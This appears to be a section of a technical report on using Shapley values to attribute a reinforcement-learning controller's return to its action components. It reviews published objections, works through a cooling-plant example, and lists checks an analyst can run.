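Beechey and colleagues (2023) made a related objection to earlier work on observations, arguing that applying Shapley values to a value function explains its predictions but has no meaningful relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. One example is a small grid with two rows of two squares below a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and north is always the best move. Going north therefore earns a total of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

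If the agent's position is unknown, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row coordinate gets a share of −0.5. But the agent goes north wherever it is, and from the lower row it earns 8 whatever it can observe, so the coordinate contributes nothing to performance.

The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function predicts zero in every position and every square gets zero credit. But in one position, the player loses unless it blocks the opponent's line. When Beechey and colleagues instead measured how hiding each square from the player changed the result, the opponent's two marks got the most credit.

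Both errors arise because hiding an observation can change what the agent does, and a payoff taken from the value function omits that change. When the players are action components, the payoff includes the change in action, because $Q(s, a_C, a'_{\bar C})$ is defined as the expected return after taking the mixed action. Suppose the agent's move in the grid had a horizontal and a vertical component, and the agent could also stay put for a penalty of 1. From the lower row, going north is worth 8 and staying is worth 7, so the vertical component gets +1 and the horizontal component gets 0. The +1 measures the gain from moving north instead of staying, whereas the row coordinate's −0.5 means the lower row is a worse place to be.

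The objection therefore doesn't rule out component attribution, provided that $Q$ is accurate. But a learned critic only predicts how well an action will perform, and good performance doesn't explain why the controller chose that action. If a valve can send water along either of two equally good pipes, the chosen direction has a share of zero compared with the other, even though something in the controller made it choose that direction.

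Beechey and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and they recommend testing any explanation based on them. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative shares of the expected return. One possible reason was that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square, which was positive for the unopened squares.

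They also report that their 2023 paper accidentally swapped the shares of a simulated taxi's two coordinates and gave a plausible explanation of the swapped numbers. That explanation relied on only some of the coalitions. This is a good reason not to trust an attribution just because it seems sensible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

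### General objections and replies

Shapley's theorem does not specify the payoff function, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* argues that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for comparing explanation methods. In the paper's example, a linear model trained to predict diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional replacement still gave those seven some credit. The paper recommends Baseline Shapley, the construction used here for action components, which gives unused inputs zero credit and has its own uniqueness proof.

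Baseline Shapley also suits machinery. Measuring a valve's position from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 doesn't change any component's share, as long as the chosen and replacement settings are the same physical positions. If a higher pump speed never lowers the payoff, whatever the other settings are, choosing a higher speed can't lower the pump's share. The analyst still has to choose the payoff and the replacement settings. Shares computed with different choices don't contradict one another, because they are answers to different questions.

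Even a well-defined share may not answer the user's question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0 and the score at $x = 1$ is 2, so $x$ gets a share of +2. But 2 is the maximum, so raising $x$ further would lower the score. Similarly, each component of a well-tuned controller is near its best setting, so a large positive share is no reason to turn a component up.

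People also don't always want to divide credit among causes. The same paper discusses a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to give the temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. A plant that needs its one fan and either of its two pumps would have the same Shapley values, but an engineer planning maintenance would do better to ask which machines are necessary.

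*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any share and any behaviour near the current input, a reasonably flexible class of models contains a model with both. A test based on the share alone therefore can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling, for example, whether slightly raising an input will raise the output. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the difference from a baseline and that treat each part of an additive model separately.

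An example with one pump shows why. Let $x$ run from 0 at idle to 1 at the chosen speed. The payoffs $3x$ and $9x - 6x^2$ are both 0 at idle and 3 at the chosen speed, so the pump's share is 3 in both cases. At the chosen speed their slopes are +3 and −3, so running the pump slightly faster would raise the first payoff and lower the second.

These are worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks with different random seeds on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, both at predicting whether increasing an input would help and at finding inputs that made little difference. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, could do better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

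The theorem has exceptions, such as linear models. It also doesn't change what the share means, which is an average of differences between payoffs that the analyst has computed. Bilodeau and colleagues mainly advise defining the question and evaluating the model repeatedly. To learn whether the pump should run faster, an analyst can try twenty speeds near the current one, and evaluating them with the critic takes almost no time. Questions about small changes don't apply to equipment that is only ever on or off.

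A group that explains models with formal logic makes a more fundamental criticism. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can assign zero to a relevant input and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review later results, which extend to continuous models whose outputs can't change abruptly. One of their examples has two on-off inputs, which this report calls a fan and a pump.

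| Fan | Pump | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −0.5 |
| Off | On | 1.5 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| On | On | 1 |

When the fan and pump are both on, the fan alone guarantees an output of 1, so by the logical definition the fan is relevant and the pump is not. If absent inputs are equally likely to be on or off, the payoffs are 0.75 for neither, 1 for the fan, 1.25 for the pump and 1 for both. The Shapley values are then 0 for the fan and 0.25 for the pump. If absent inputs are instead set to "off", the pump still gets the larger share, 1 against 0.5 for the fan.

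Létoffé and colleagues blame the payoff function. In their version, a coalition is worth 1 if its settings guarantee the same output, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The fan then gets 1 and the pump gets 0. This works well for identifying what would keep the output as it is, but it discards the size of each effect. In the cooling plant, suppose each component is either idle or at its chosen setting. With a tolerance of \$1, the fan and pump together guarantee a payoff close enough to \$21, so they get 1/2 each and the valve gets nothing. With a tolerance of 50 cents, all three are needed and each gets 1/3.

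Létoffé and colleagues compared the five most important inputs under SHAP and under their own method on eleven datasets, scoring identical rankings as 1. The average score ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small flower dataset, and was below 0.55 on nine of the eleven. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the flower data. Low scores are also expected when two methods use different payoffs, and they don't show which method is more useful.

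Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its part in scientific discoveries, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that the pump's share includes its effect when the fan is off, when the pump raises the output by 2. Whether this credit misleads the engineer depends on whether she cares about that case. With "off" as the replacement, the interaction between the fan and pump is 1 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −2, so if interactions were reported, she could see that she shouldn't rely on the individual shares.

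### Causes and impossible combinations

Component attribution has a clear advantage over observation attribution because an engineer can set the pump to idle and observe the effect, but she can't change the weather. When the payoffs come from a plant or a simulator, each one is the result of an actual intervention in that system.

Payoffs estimated from records lack this advantage. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives an example in which three variables cause an outcome and also cause a fourth variable, which has no effect on the outcome. Each variable's share measures how much it helps to predict the outcome. The fourth variable's share is 0.26, and each cause's share is 0.16. Removing the fourth variable does not reduce accuracy, but removing one of the causes reduces the explained variation from 75% to 62.5%.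 In a plant's log, the fourth variable might be a valve that opens whenever other machines work hard. If the analyst moves only the valve in a simulator, its share falls to zero.

Some interventions produce combinations that never occur in operation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley explanations mislead partly because they count coalitions that should be disallowed. Suppose a safety interlock prevents the cooling plant's pump from running without the fan. If the analyst drops every order in which the pump joins before the fan, the fan always adds 4, the pump 6 and the valve 1. If the analyst keeps all the orders and lets the interlock switch the pump off, the shares keep their ordinary values of 7 for the fan, 3 for the pump and 1 for the valve, because a pump without the fan was already worth nothing. Both treatments are reasonable, but they rank the fan and pump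 differently.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) generalizes the first treatment into the cause-before-effect method mentioned earlier, which gives up the symmetry property. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* objects that the results are sensitive to how much causal knowledge the user supplies. That knowledge is reliable for an interlock, but leaving out a combination that is merely rare is harder to justify.

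Rare combinations are even riskier when a critic supplies the payoffs, because a critic that has to extrapolate to them can accidentally make the attributions misleading. The same critique cites work in which researchers produced a similar effect deliberately. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved fairly on the unrealistic mixtures that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

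### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to freeze one component and measure the return. If the critic's estimates are accurate, freezing the pump at idle for the noon step should lower the return by the full \$6. A loss larger than the pump's \$3 share therefore doesn't mean that the attribution is wrong.

The result also depends on the setting at which a component is frozen. Freezing the valve at its usual 0.80 changes nothing, although idling it costs \$1. Freezing the pump at its average of 0.25 tests whether adjusting it at noon was worthwhile. The engineer should also look at individual runs, since occasional breakdowns may not show up in an average.

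| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one component | A wrong prediction for that combination | Components that back each other up |
| Compare critic and rollout payoffs for several coalitions | Critic errors that distort the shares | Errors in the simulator, and in untested coalitions |
| Try many settings of one component | A better setting that the actor missed | Improvements that need several changes at once |
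| Vary the replacement values | Conclusions that depend on one comparison | Critic errors that affect every comparison |
| Retrain the critic with the policy fixed | Chance variation in the critic | Errors caused by gaps in the data |
| Retrain the whole controller with new seeds | Habits specific to one training run | Habits that every run learns |

In the cooling plant, the fan's share ranged from 0 to 10 across the six replacements tried earlier, while the valve's share was always positive. It is therefore safer to conclude that the valve helped than that the fan mattered most, even though the valve's share is small.

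Retraining the critic shows how noisy the estimates are, while retraining the controller shows how much the policy varies between training runs. If new critics for the same policy give the pump shares of −1, 2 and 6, the estimates are too noisy to use. If new controllers have different shares and rollouts confirm the differences, the controllers work differently. If half of them run fan A and half run fan B with equal returns, the choice was probably due to chance in training. If every controller runs the pump hard and rollouts show a gain each time, they probably do so because it works well in this plant, although a shared starting point or shared data could also explain it.

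### What the method can't show

Shapley values don't reveal a controller's goals, because the analyst chooses the payoff to divide among the components. That payoff can be a safety cost that the training reward never included. For example, a fan may get most of the credit for preventing overheating even if the controller learned to run it only to save electricity.

The method also can't show how the controller computes its actions. If an engineer replaced the neural network with a lookup table that gave the same action in every state, all the shares based on measured return would stay the same. So those shares can't show whether the network predicts the afternoon heat or has simply learned to speed up the pump at noon.

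Finally, each attribution applies to one state, so even a thousand of them don't establish how the policy behaves in other states. The simulated taxi policies that behaved identically for five jobs had very different chances of completing seven. A controller could likewise run its pump sensibly in every state an engineer has tested but switch it off in one she hasn't.
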